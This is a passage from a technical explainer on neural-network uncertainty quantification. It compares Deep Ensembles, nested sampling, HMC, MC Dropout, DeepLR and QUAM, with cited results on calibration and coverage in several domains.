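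Winheim and colleagues compared DENSE with a Deep Ensemble on data with one branch and varying noise, using five members each. The average negative log-likelihood was −1.33 for DENSE and −1.21 for the Deep Ensemble, a small difference given how much the Deep Ensemble's results varied between trials. Both became less certain inside a gap in the training inputs. But the spread of DENSE's predictions combines noise in the data with uncertainty from limited data, and Winheim and colleagues concede that the two cannot be separated afterwards.

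### How nested sampling weights different solutions

An epistemic second peak raises a different problem, which is how much weight each basin should get. As the section on likelihood weighting explained, the answer depends on both the basin's likelihood and its volume. Nested sampling, a method due to John Skilling, estimates both. It works as follows:

1. Draw n networks at random from the prior. These are the live points.
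2. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood and record it.
3. Replace it with a new random draw from the prior, accepting only a network with a higher likelihood than the one removed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining region is too small to matter.

Each removal cuts off a thin layer of the prior. On average, the share of the prior that remains after i steps is about

Xᵢ = e^(−i/n)

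so with 1,000 live points each step removes about 0.1% of what is left. If Lᵢ is the likelihood of the i-th removed point, *BAMBI* (2011) gives the volume of its layer as wᵢ = ½(Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ₊₁). The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is then approximately

Z = L₁w₁ + L₂w₂ + L₃w₃ + …

Each removed point has posterior weight Lᵢwᵢ/Z, where Lᵢ is its likelihood and wᵢ is the volume it represents. Summing Lᵢwᵢ over the points in one basin gives that basin's local evidence, and the ratio of two local evidences is the ratio of the basins' posterior probabilities. In the earlier one-parameter example, where weighting by likelihood alone gave basin A 73%, this method would give it the correct share, about 21%.

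Nested sampling also reaches regions where random draws from the prior would almost never land. In the earlier ten-parameter example, only 1 in 10²⁰ prior draws fitted the data well. Since ln(10²⁰) is about 46, nested sampling with 1,000 live points would reach a region containing that fraction of the prior after about 46,000 replacements.

*Accelerated Bayesian inference using deep learning* (2019) identifies the main difficulty as drawing an independent replacement point above the likelihood threshold, which gets harder as the permitted region shrinks. The software used in *O Mirror, Where Art Thou?* (2026) trains neural networks to propose suitable points. According to *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), the running time typically grows in proportion to the number of live points, while the sampling error falls only with the square root of that number.

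Nested sampling can miss a basin too. If a basin occupies 0.1% of the permitted region when it separates from the rest, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 live points will be in it. For a basin that occupies 1%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

### Two solutions in a network with nine parameters

Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used nested sampling to test whether a very small network can have more than one plausible solution. They drew 30, 100, 10 and 80 records from the four corners of a square and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.5 to each record. One diagonal pair of corners is in class 1 and the other is in class 0. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, for a total of nine parameters.

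The prior was uniform between −5 and 5 for every parameter. With 1,000 live points, nested sampling found 14 basins whose local evidence was at least a thousandth of the largest. Most were duplicates, because swapping the two hidden units or reversing their signs, with compensating changes elsewhere, gives eight copies of every solution. Yallup and colleagues then restricted the prior to exclude the copies, which left two basins. The combined predictions looked the same as before.

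The two solutions divided the square between the classes differently. One contained the network with the highest likelihood on the training data, but the other did better on ten new datasets with fresh noise. Weighting the two by local evidence gave a class boundary that no single network of this size can produce.

Yallup and colleagues conclude that combining the solutions takes the best features of each, but their scores support a weaker claim. They averaged the log-likelihoods of individual networks drawn from each solution or from the full posterior. Because the full posterior includes both solutions, its average on the new data had to fall between theirs. Scoring the networks' averaged prediction instead would have measured the benefit of combining the solutions.

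Yallup and colleagues also argue that an ensemble has a "vanishingly small chance" of weighting the two solutions in the right ratio, because the number of training runs that end in a basin need not match its posterior probability. They did not train an ensemble to measure this error. In the table for the new route, changing the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 worsened the score by only 0.2 nats per ride when the prediction kept both peaks. In Yallup and colleagues' results, even the exact posterior weights were not the best for new data, since the solution with the lower training likelihood scored better alone.

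This is a classification problem, so the second solution appears as a second group of predicted probabilities. Reporting only the average probability hides that group.

### When a predictive distribution keeps several peaks

Two basins produce two peaks only if their networks predict different outcomes. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found a way to check this exactly for a simplified network. They drew 200,000 random settings of its hidden layer from a Gaussian distribution and assumed that one of these settings was correct. Only the output weights were then left to learn. For a fixed hidden layer and a Gaussian prior on the output weights, that is ordinary Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact Gaussian answer. The predictive distribution is therefore a weighted sum of 200,000 Gaussians:

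p(y|x,D) = Σⱼ Pⱼ × Normal(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²(x)), with Pⱼ ∝ ρⱼLⱼ

Here ρⱼ is the prior probability of hidden layer j, and Lⱼ is the likelihood of the training data averaged over the output weights. Likelihood weighting is correct in this case because the hidden layers are untrained draws from the prior. The averaging in Lⱼ also accounts for volume, but only for the output weights.

Fisher and Marzouk varied the number of records n, the number of hidden units p and the number of inputs d, and counted the hidden layers with a weight above one in a million. The result depended mainly on how n compares with p:

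- **Many more hidden units than records.** The output weights can fit almost any targets, so many hidden layers do well.
- **Many more records than hidden units.** No hidden layer fits well, and many fit about equally badly.
- **About as many records as hidden units.** One or a few hidden layers fit much better than the rest and take nearly all the weight, often leaving a single peak.

With ten inputs, up to 98% of the hidden layers exceeded the threshold in some settings. Equal weighting would give each of the 200,000 layers a weight of five in a million, so the data had done little to distinguish between them. With 100 inputs, many of the predictive distributions had several clear peaks. The counts followed a similar pattern when Fisher and Marzouk used only 20 or 2,000 hidden layers, and when they reduced the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0001.

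A single surviving peak might mean only that the random draws missed other good hidden layers. To test this, they worked out which outputs of the hidden units would maximise Lⱼ, using a conjecture for rectified linear units that they checked numerically. They then constructed 1,000 hidden layers that produce such outputs and therefore fit the training data equally well. These layers made different predictions at new inputs, and several peaks now appeared even with as many records as hidden units. Adding data also didn't reduce the variance of the predictions when the network grew with it, with n, p and d kept in proportion.

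The 1,000 constructed hidden layers have the same prior probability and the same likelihood, so weighting them equally is correct. An ensemble of five could still give a predictive distribution that is far too narrow, because it would contain only a few of the peaks. Fisher and Marzouk describe approximations based on a single solution as overconfident for the same reason, though they did not compare these approximations with a trained ensemble.

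They also say that the peaks could merge into one broad hump, because real hidden layers vary continuously and intermediate ones might fill the gaps. An approximation based on a single good solution would then still understate the uncertainty, but a Gaussian summary would do much less harm. They add that the full Bayesian predictive distribution may itself be poorly calibrated, and that many approximations predict better in practice.

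### Peaks from resampling, seeds and masks

Bagging, Deep Ensembles and MC Dropout can all produce a second peak, but for different reasons:

| Method | What can create a second peak | Weight of that peak |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | One influential record that some resamples omit | Share of resamples that omit it, about 37% |
| Deep Ensembles | A second basin | Share of training runs that end there |
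| MC Dropout | One influential unit that some masks switch off | Dropout rate |

None of these weights is the posterior probability of the second prediction. Suppose the commuter has logged one ride at five in the morning, which took 45 minutes, and networks trained without it predict 30. With bagging, about 63% of the members have that ride in their training sample and predict 45, while the other 37% predict 30. Those shares would be the same whether the ride was typical or a fluke.

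MC Dropout can also produce peaks that the posterior lacks. If one hidden unit supplies the whole prediction of a 10-minute delay, a dropout rate of 0.3 gives a prediction of 0 in 30% of passes and, after rescaling, 14.3 minutes in the rest, even if the data leave no doubt that the delay is 10 minutes. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) calls the method "erroneously multi-modal", citing Le Folgoc and colleagues. In a wide layer, however, the sum of 100 small, independent contributions roughly follows a bell curve, so the passes show one peak whatever the shape of the posterior.

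There seems to be no published study that compares likelihood-weighted networks with all three methods on the same data and plots the resulting distributions. The experiment of Yao and colleagues comes closest, though it includes neither Bagging nor data with two branches. Their training data had 80 points in two outer regions and only two in the middle. The coverage figures appeared earlier, and the other columns help to explain them:

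| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Root-mean-square error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.40 |
| Ensemble | 84% | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.65 |
| Dropout | 60% | 1.64 | 1.45 | −5.99 |

Dropout's intervals were wider than the ensemble's but contained far fewer outcomes, because its less accurate predictions often put the intervals in the wrong place. The ensemble's coverage almost matched HMC's, but its log-likelihood was much worse, so the outcomes it missed must have been much further from its predictions, relative to the uncertainty it predicted. This suggests that its tails were too short.

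*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) isolates the effect of the weights by combining the same ten Bayesian networks in different ways. When the networks were fitted with HMC, the plotted predictions looked almost identical under equal weights, stacking and pseudo-BMA. With six-layer networks fitted by variational inference, pseudo-BMA did worse than equal weights in one task but better in the other, while stacking did at least as well as equal weights in both.

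*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses plots to compare several methods with HMC on a small classification problem, two interlocking crescents of points. Every method except the paper's own, which a later section describes, missed the uncertainty in regions far from the boundary between the classes. The paper attributes this to gradient descent, which didn't find the solutions that make different predictions there.

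### From small networks to large ones

A larger network does not remove the errors caused by Gaussian outputs. It may learn the mean and variance of the commuter's delays more accurately, but it will still predict a single broad peak between 0 and 10.

We know much less about how often large networks have separate epistemic peaks. Yallup and colleagues put the practical limit of nested sampling at about 1,000 parameters, so nobody can repeat their experiment on a large image classifier. They expect competing solutions to become more common as networks grow. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe the posterior of large networks as many basins separated by regions of high loss, and say that methods confined to one basin systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

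Izmailov and colleagues found less separation in a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, about 20,000 parameters. They ran two HMC chains from different random starting points on a regression problem with one input, and the chains gave similar predictive distributions, with high uncertainty away from the data. This agrees with the connected regions they inferred for their image classifier. However, the conditions were favourable because a network with the same architecture and prior had generated the data.

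If large networks do have connected regions of good solutions, their predictive distributions may have one broad peak more often than two separate ones. These are hard to tell apart with a small ensemble. Even if predictions were drawn uniformly from a range, one in eight five-member ensembles would have a gap wider than half that range and appear to have two peaks.

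## How often ensemble intervals turn out too narrow

In most of the studies described here, ensemble intervals were too narrow, in one case by a factor of about eight. In others, they were roughly the right width or too wide. These results don't show how often intervals are too narrow in general, because the researchers didn't pick their problems at random, and some used Deep Ensembles as a baseline for their own methods.

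All the ensembles weight their members equally, and none of the studies compares equal weights with likelihood weights on the same networks. Arithmetic can still rule out the weights as the main cause of some errors. If one of M members deviates from the average prediction by d, the others' deviations must add up to −d, so the variance of the predictions is at least d²/(M − 1). No member can therefore lie more than √(M − 1) standard deviations from the average, which is 2 for five members and 2.6 for eight.

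If the true value lies outside the range of the members' predictions, they are all too high or all too low, and no weighting can correct the average. Reweighting also can't widen the spread beyond half the distance between the lowest and highest predictions, which for eight members is at most twice the equal-weight spread.

### Forest biomass

*Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes* (Young and Keshav, 2026) reports the figures for the biomass comparison mentioned earlier. NASA's GEDI mission uses a laser to estimate forest biomass at scattered points, and the networks predict those estimates from satellite images. The main dataset has about 145,000 laser measurements from one region of Colombia. Each ensemble had five networks, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

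They report coverage at one, two and three predicted standard deviations. They also divide each error by the predicted standard deviation to get a z-score. If the predicted widths are right, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. A larger standard deviation means the intervals are too narrow.

| Measure | Ideal | Ensemble trained on squared error | Ensemble that predicts variances | MC Dropout |
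|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 41.8% | 71.4% | 24.1% |
| Coverage at 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Coverage at 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 82.3% | 96.5% | 73.1% |
| Standard deviation of z-scores | 1 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The squared-error ensemble's intervals are too narrow mainly because they omit the noise. About 30% of outcomes lay more than two spreads from its average, which put them outside the range of all five predictions, so reweighting the networks could not have moved the average to any of them. MC Dropout also omits the noise, because its uncertainty came only from variation across 100 passes. Its coverage at one standard deviation was between 24% and 28% in all five regions Young and Keshav studied.

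By contrast, the ensemble that predicts variances covers slightly more outcomes than it should at one standard deviation, but at three it misses 3.5% instead of 0.3%. Multiplying every interval by a factor large enough to fix this would make the narrower intervals too wide. The Gaussian summary's tails may be too short, or the networks may predict far too little noise at some locations.

Young and Keshav suggest that the intervals are also too narrow because each network receives the satellite data for its target location but not how much the laser measurements nearby vary. Their method uses those measurements, and its z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.00. If they are right, changing the ensemble's weights or adding more networks of the same kind would not supply the missing information.

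They also tested random forests, which apply Bagging to decision trees, using only the disagreement between trees as the uncertainty. With 1,000 equally weighted trees, coverage at one standard deviation was far too low at 7% when each tree used one yes-or-no question about the input. It rose to 40% with up to six questions in a row and to 75%, slightly too high, with up to ten. Trees with few questions average over many records, so they agree closely. Deeper trees follow individual records, so their disagreement probably includes some of the noise.

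### Energies and forces between atoms

Chemists train neural networks to replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Repeating such a calculation gives almost exactly the same answer, so the data contain little noise for an ensemble to omit. If the spread of the ensemble's predictions is much smaller than their errors, something other than omitted noise must be the cause.

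Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks for each of several systems. They deliberately tested many of them on hotter or higher-energy arrangements of atoms than those in the training data. For each system, they found the multiple of the ensemble's spread needed to contain 90% of the errors in the predicted forces. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread were the right size, this multiple would be about 1.6.

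| System | Training data | Test data | Multiple containing 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Simulations at 300 to 1,000 K | New arrangements at up to 1,500 K | 14 |
| Liquid water | 300 arrangements with the lowest energies | Arrangements with higher energies | 7.7 |
| Benzene molecule | 250 arrangements with the lowest energies | Arrangements with higher energies | 1.4 |

By this measure, the spread was too small by a factor of about eight for aluminium and five for water, and slightly too large for benzene. The benzene networks also had a different design, so the difference may not be due to the molecule.

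For aluminium, errors were generally about ten times the spread. With eight members, an error of more than 2.6 spreads means that the true force lies outside the range of all the predictions, so typically all eight networks were wrong in the same direction. Reweighting can at most double the spread, so the main problem is that no member predicted a force close to the true one.

A smaller experiment by Kahle and Zipoli shows how this can happen. They trained eight networks on the energy of a pair of atoms at ten distances, calculated from a known formula. Beyond those distances, the networks' predictions deviated from the formula in the same direction, so their spread stayed small where their errors were large. That direction depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. When Kahle and Zipoli assigned a random mix of activation functions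 to the units of each network, the predictions at large distances varied more. HMC gave the most plausible uncertainty of the three methods, with a sharp increase outside the data, though this comparison rests on plots of one very simple problem.

Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, give a more favourable and more recent picture. They trained ensembles of five small networks on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, keeping 781 for testing, and on 7,165 small organic molecules. They also repeated the titanium dioxide experiment with a fifth of the training data. The first three columns of figures are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom:

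| Training data | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Average spread | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all data | 6 | 9 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth | 35 | 291 | 46 | 0.20 |
| Organic molecules | 7 | 15 | 12 | 0.14 |

The calibration error is the root mean square of the differences between stated and observed coverage at many levels. A value of 0.10 means that coverage is typically off by about 10 percentage points, but it doesn't show whether coverage is too high or too low. The other columns help show the direction. With all the titanium dioxide data, the average spread was larger than the root-mean-square error, so the ensemble's intervals were not too narrow on average.

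With a fifth of the data, the root-mean-square error was six times the average spread, but this ratio may overstate the ensemble's overconfidence. The mean absolute error was only 35, so a few very large errors must dominate the root-mean-square error. The spread also seems to have been much larger for the structures with those errors, because the ensemble's average negative log-likelihood was −3.3, whereas a constant spread of 46 would have given about 18.

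One of the variational methods in the same test shows why calibration error is not enough on its own. With the reduced data, it had the lowest calibration error (0.05) but an average negative log-likelihood of 58. Its coverage was close to the stated level for most structures, but it gave small uncertainties to some predictions with very large errors, and coverage counts each miss once regardless of its size.

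Farris and colleagues drew their training and test structures from the same collections, whereas Kahle and Zipoli tested on more extreme arrangements. This may explain much of the difference in their results. It would also fit the two-atom experiment, where the shared errors appeared at distances beyond those used in training.

The spread was also useful for ranking predictions by error. When the networks had all the training data, 42% of the titanium dioxide structures in the top quarter for spread were also in the top quarter for error. When they had a fifth of the data, 55% were. Chance would give 25%. In the El Niño forecasts of *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, disagreement between members also grew as forecast errors grew. These findings support using the spread as a warning, but they don't show whether the intervals are wide enough, because a spread can rank errors well and still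 be too small everywhere by the same factor.

### Simulations with a known answer

In a simulation, researchers can compare an interval with the true function instead of with noisy outcomes. *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Tan, Wang and McBeth, 2025) does this for two differential equations with known solutions. A physics-informed network learns both to fit observations and to satisfy an equation. Each network had 200 noisy observations and 500 points where the loss penalised violations of the equation, with extra points along the boundary in the second problem.

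Nominal 95% intervals from an ensemble of 20 networks contained the exact solution at 38% of test points in the first problem and 63% in the second. Intervals from a Bayesian network sampled with HMC contained it at 87% and 100%. The first problem's test range extended beyond the training data, which explains at most part of the ensemble's shortfall. If the test points were evenly spaced, a quarter of them lay outside the training range. Even if the ensemble's intervals failed to contain the solution at all of those points, they contained it at only about half of the rest.

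The networks also had to estimate an unknown constant in each equation. In the first problem, the ensemble estimated 0.6976 with a stated uncertainty of 0.0001. The true value was 0.7, so the error was 24 times the stated uncertainty. In the second, it estimated 0.99 with a stated uncertainty of 0.09, and the true value was 1, so the error was about a ninth of the stated uncertainty. The same method thus gave an uncertainty that was far too small for the first constant and may have been too large for the second.

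The low coverage likely arose because all 20 networks trained on the same 200 observations and so shared the errors in them. The ensemble therefore lacked the networks that other noisy samples would have produced. This explanation is an inference, because Tan and colleagues did not test resampling or different weights. Omitted noise can't explain the low coverage, because the target was the exact solution rather than noisy observations.

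In *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models* (2022), Ries, Adams and colleagues compared Bagging, Deep Ensembles and MCMC on 100 simulated datasets. The outcome variable was a curve plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the training data left out a block of inputs. They used 100 networks in each ensemble, with one hidden layer of 2 to 40 units, and constructed 90% intervals.

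The reference model already had the right formula for the curve and only had to estimate its coefficients. Its intervals had the stated coverage. Both ensembles' intervals had extremely low coverage, although Bagging's were slightly wider than the Deep Ensemble's.

The widths suggest that the ensembles' intervals didn't allow enough for noise. Even with perfect knowledge of the curve, a 90% interval for a new outcome must be about 3.3 wide to allow for the noise. The ensembles' intervals were narrower than the reference model's, which did allow for it. Ries and colleagues don't say whether they added noise to the ensembles' intervals, but either they left it out or the networks greatly underestimated it.

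The second fault was that the uncertainty of both ensembles barely increased inside the gap in the training data. Missing noise would not cause this, because the noise was the same at every input. The ensembles apparently lacked networks that fitted the data but made different predictions in the gap.

With ten or more hidden units, sampling the posterior with MCMC avoided overconfidence in the gap, where its intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes. But the intervals became so wide that they gave little information about the outcome. With 40 units, their average width was 27.

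Ries and colleagues also simulated a two-class problem and built 90% intervals for the true probability of a class. This probability has no noise, so the intervals measure only epistemic uncertainty. MCMC had the right coverage in networks with more than two units per layer. Bagging had the right coverage with five units per layer, but its coverage fell in larger networks. The Deep Ensemble's coverage was much too low.

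Resampling therefore helped here, which suggests that the Deep Ensemble's main fault was missing members. Jain and Bates likewise found that varying the seed leaves out part of the disagreement due to the data. Ries and colleagues also cite a study by Kompa, Snoek and Beam, which found low coverage for ensembles and dropout on a regression problem. In classification, all the methods it tested had adequate coverage on data like the training data, but coverage was generally poor once the data changed.

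### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues compared a Deep Ensemble with HMC on a much larger network. The ensemble was more confident than HMC but, if anything, less confident than its accuracy on new photographs justified.

The ensemble's average prediction had lower entropy than HMC's, which indicates greater confidence. The highest class probability, a second measure of confidence, tended to be smaller than the share of correct answers for both methods.

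HMC was trained on 40,960 photographs, because that number divided evenly among the processors, while the other methods used all 50,000. More data should make predictions somewhat more confident, so part of the difference may come from the extra data rather than the method.

HMC and the Deep Ensemble both average their networks with equal weights, so equal weighting can't by itself explain their difference in confidence. Their networks came from different distributions. Results from another sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, support this reading. It adds random noise to each training step and also weights its networks equally. Its confidence was close to HMC's with small steps and lower with larger ones. The experiment doesn't show whether reweighting the Deep Ensemble's networks would have brought their average closer to HMC's.

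HMC's extra uncertainty helped slightly with unfamiliar images. On pictures of house numbers, HMC had a separation score of 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85, but on photographs of other objects, both scored about 0.86 or slightly less. HMC was also better calibrated than an ensemble of ten on film reviews, so the ensemble's good calibration on photographs does not carry over to every dataset.

### When averaging makes predictions underconfident

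Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that averaging does not always improve calibration. Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the individual networks are overconfident and worsens it otherwise.

Suppose three networks put the probability of a long delay at 90%, 80% and 40%. A network's confidence is the probability it gives its most likely class, so their confidences are 90%, 80% and 60%, which average 77%. Averaging their predictions gives a 70% probability of a long delay, so the ensemble's confidence is only 70%. Averaging can never raise confidence above the members' average, because when members favour different classes, their probabilities partly cancel out. But it often raises accuracy, and if the members' confidence matched their accuracy, the ensemble will then tend to be underconfident.

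Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of several small sets of 1,000 to 5,000 photographs. Averaging the networks' predictions lowered confidence every time. This improved calibration on one dataset, where the individual networks were overconfident. It made calibration worse on two others, one where the networks were already close to calibrated and one where they were underconfident.

Underconfident networks are common in image classification because of a training method called mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Networks trained on such labels learn to give less extreme probabilities.

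Other ways of obtaining members had the same effect. The next table compares the expected calibration error, in percentage points, of single networks with that of the average of 20, all trained with mixup on the full datasets. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. SWAG draws its networks from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the parameters that one training run passes through.

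| Dataset | Method | Single networks | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC Dropout | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC Dropout | 4.9 | 9.1 |

A similar calculation applies to regression. For any outcome y, the squared error of an equal-weight average is

(μ̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The last term is the square of the spread, so disagreement between members reduces the ensemble's squared error by that amount. The variance formula adds the same amount to the ensemble's predicted variance.

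In the first bus example, the members' variances averaged 10 and the square of the spread was 6. If the members are calibrated, their squared errors also average 10, and the ensemble's squared error averages 10 − 6 = 4. The ensemble's predicted variance is 10 + 6 = 16, so its standard deviation is twice as large as it should be. The ensemble's intervals would be too narrow only if the members' squared errors averaged more than 10 + 2 × 6 = 22. Overfitted members can exceed 22 because they learn their variances from errors on the training data, which are smaller than their errors on new data.

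Rahaman and Thiery correct the average with temperature scaling, which raises each class probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A τ below 1 increases confidence. For example, τ = 0.5 turns probabilities of 70% and 30% into 84% and 16%. They choose τ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

If the modeller calibrates each network before averaging, the averaging makes the result underconfident again. Rahaman and Thiery therefore average first and then calibrate the result, which they found could halve the expected calibration error of a standard ensemble on several small datasets. This last step leaves the members and their weights unchanged, so the error it corrects comes from how the ensemble summarises the members' predictions.

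A single temperature cannot correct calibration errors that vary with the input. Rahaman and Thiery sorted test photographs by their distance from the training set, using a similarity measure learned by another network. The ensemble's predictive entropy rose with distance, as it should, but accuracy fell faster than confidence. An ensemble can therefore be underconfident about familiar images and overconfident about unfamiliar ones, even if its average calibration looks good.

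### Averaging densities or averaging quantiles

When members predict distributions over a number, the modeller can combine them with equal weights in two ways. The usual method averages their densities, which gives the mixture used in the earlier sections. The alternative averages their quantiles, so the ensemble's 97.5th percentile, for example, is the average of the members' 97.5th percentiles.

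If every member predicts a Gaussian, averaging the quantiles gives another Gaussian, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members'. In the first bus example, the standard deviations are √8, √10 and √12, which average 3.15 minutes, so the 95% interval runs from 23.8 to 36.2 minutes. Averaging the densities instead gives a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and summarizing the mixture as a Gaussian gives an interval from 22.2 to 37.8 minutes.

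For Gaussian members, the quantile average never has a larger standard deviation than the density average, because it does not include the disagreement between the members' means. Moving the three predictions from 27, 30 and 33 minutes to 20, 30 and 40 would leave the quantile average's width unchanged.

Whether this is an advantage depends on what the members' own variances include. If the members are calibrated, as in the regression example above, the ensemble's errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Both intervals are then too wide, but the quantile-averaged one is closer to the right width.

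Quantile averaging fails badly when the disagreement between networks reflects real ignorance. On the commuter's new route, 70% of the networks predict no delay and 30% predict a delay of 10 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes. Averaging their quantiles gives a Gaussian centred on 3 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, so its 95% interval runs from 2 to 4 minutes. If delays follow the 70/30 mixture of the two predictions, only about 2 rides in 100,000 fall inside that interval. Averaging the networks' densities with the same weights keeps both peaks, at 0 and 10 minutes.

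## Methods that look for plausible networks training misses

When every member of an ensemble is wrong in the same direction, as in the aluminium experiment, the modeller needs networks that ordinary training did not produce. Researchers have tried forcing a network towards a different prediction, searching for networks that disagree, admitting every network above a likelihood threshold, and starting MCMC from trained networks. All four use the likelihood to decide which networks to include, whereas likelihood weighting only shifts weight among networks the modeller already has.

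### Forcing a different prediction

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, measure how far a prediction at one input can move before the network stops explaining the training data. Their method, DeepLR, uses the likelihood-ratio test. For a candidate value c of the prediction at input x₀, the test statistic is

T(c) = 2 × [highest log-likelihood of any network − highest log-likelihood of any network that predicts c at x₀]

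Wilks proved in 1938 that, under certain conditions and with enough data, T(c) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when c is the true value. A variable with that distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the 95% interval contains every c with T(c) ≤ 3.84. A value is in the interval if the best network that predicts it fits at most 1.92 nats worse than the best network overall.

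Suppose the commuter has logged 16 rides at five o'clock that average 30 minutes, with a noise standard deviation of 4 minutes. For a model that estimates only this average, T(c) = 16(c − 30)²/4² = (c − 30)². The interval runs from 28.04 to 31.96 minutes, the same as the textbook interval.

For a neural network, the exact calculation would require a new training run for every c. DeepLR approximates it:

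1. Train a network on the data.
2. Copy it and train the copy to keep the original predictions at the training inputs but predict a higher value at x₀. The training set contains several copies of this extra point, which together count as one record.
3. Train another copy in the same way towards a lower value.
4. Mix the outputs of the original and an altered network in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, choosing λ so that the mixture predicts c at x₀.
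5. Calculate T(c) for this mixture on the real data, and keep c if T(c) ≤ 3.84.

The interval can be asymmetric because the modeller tests the two directions separately. Suppose the original network predicts 30 minutes for a five o'clock ride. An altered network that predicts 40 has T = 4, and one that predicts 20 has T = 16. If the noise is constant and the original network is at a maximum of the likelihood, T grows with the square of λ. The prediction can then rise by 10 × √(3.84/4) = 9.8 minutes but fall by only 10 × √(3.84/16) = 4.9. The interval therefore runs from 25.1 to 39.8 minutes. An ensemble's usual interval extends equally far in both directions, so it can't show that the data rule out low values more firmly than high ones.

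Sluijterman and colleagues compared DeepLR with an ensemble of ten networks on 80 points from a parabola, with a gap in the middle where the network's prediction was biased. DeepLR's interval widened in the gap and became strongly asymmetric, while the ensemble's intervals were symmetric around a biased prediction. In a classification problem with a similar gap, the ensemble's intervals were far too narrow because its members all interpolated across the gap in nearly the same way.

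Images gave similar results. Sluijterman and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then rotated a one by 90 degrees. DeepLR's interval for the probability of a "one" widened to 0.05 to 1.00, while those of an ensemble and MC Dropout widened less. With photographs of planes and cars, DeepLR was uncertain about unfamiliar objects but also about some ordinary planes and cars, and the researchers could only guess why. These experiments show intervals for selected inputs and don't measure how often the intervals contain the truth.

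The theoretical case for correct coverage is also incomplete. Sluijterman and colleagues prove a version of Wilks's theorem that allows more parameters than records, but they concede that they can't show its assumptions hold in practice. One assumption is that training can reach the true function. Stronger regularisation limits the functions that training can reach. It made the intervals narrower in their experiments, but too much would exclude the true function.

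Randomness in training is also a problem for large datasets. With 10,000 records, the cut-off of 1.92 nats is only about 0.0002 nats per record, and two runs of the same procedure can easily differ by more than that. Sluijterman and colleagues report that repeated runs give slightly different intervals, and that the differences grow with the size of the dataset.

DeepLR can extend an interval to include a peak that training missed, but the interval doesn't show that there are two separate peaks. Suppose networks in basins A and B fit the log equally well and predict 30 and 45 minutes for the five o'clock ride. With constant Gaussian noise, an average of their outputs fits the log at least as well as either network, because squared error is convex. So if DeepLR found basin B, its interval would include 37.5 minutes, which neither network predicts. DeepLR may also fail to find B, since both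 altered networks start as copies of the network in A.

### Searching for networks that disagree

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* describes a method called QUAM, which searches for networks that fit the data about as well as a chosen reference network but make a different prediction. It estimates the integral

epistemic uncertainty = ∫ KL(p(y|x,θ_ref), p(y|x,θ)) p(θ|D) dθ

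A network θ contributes a lot to the integral only if it is plausible and its predictions differ from those of the reference network θ_ref. Suppose the reference network predicts a 10% chance that a ride will have a long delay, as do networks with 70% of the posterior probability. Networks with the other 30% predict a 60% chance. The divergence between these two predictions is 0.55 nats, so the integral is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.17. If every member of an ensemble agreed with the reference network, the ensemble's estimate of the integral would be zero.

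The paper attributes such misses to gradient descent, which first learns the input features most strongly related to the target because they reduce the loss fastest. Separate runs therefore tend to rely on the same features and end in the same large basin. In a small problem with three classes, a network could fit the training data well and assign a particular test point to a class that no network from a Deep Ensemble or MC Dropout predicted for it.

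QUAM's search starts from the reference network and changes its parameters to minimise

−(divergence from the reference at x) + c × (training loss − reference loss − slack)

The slack is the amount of extra loss the modeller will tolerate. The search runs in several rounds and increases c each time, which raises the penalty for exceeding the slack. Repeated searches of this kind tended to find networks with similar predictions, so QUAM runs one search for each class and pushes the prediction at x towards that class.

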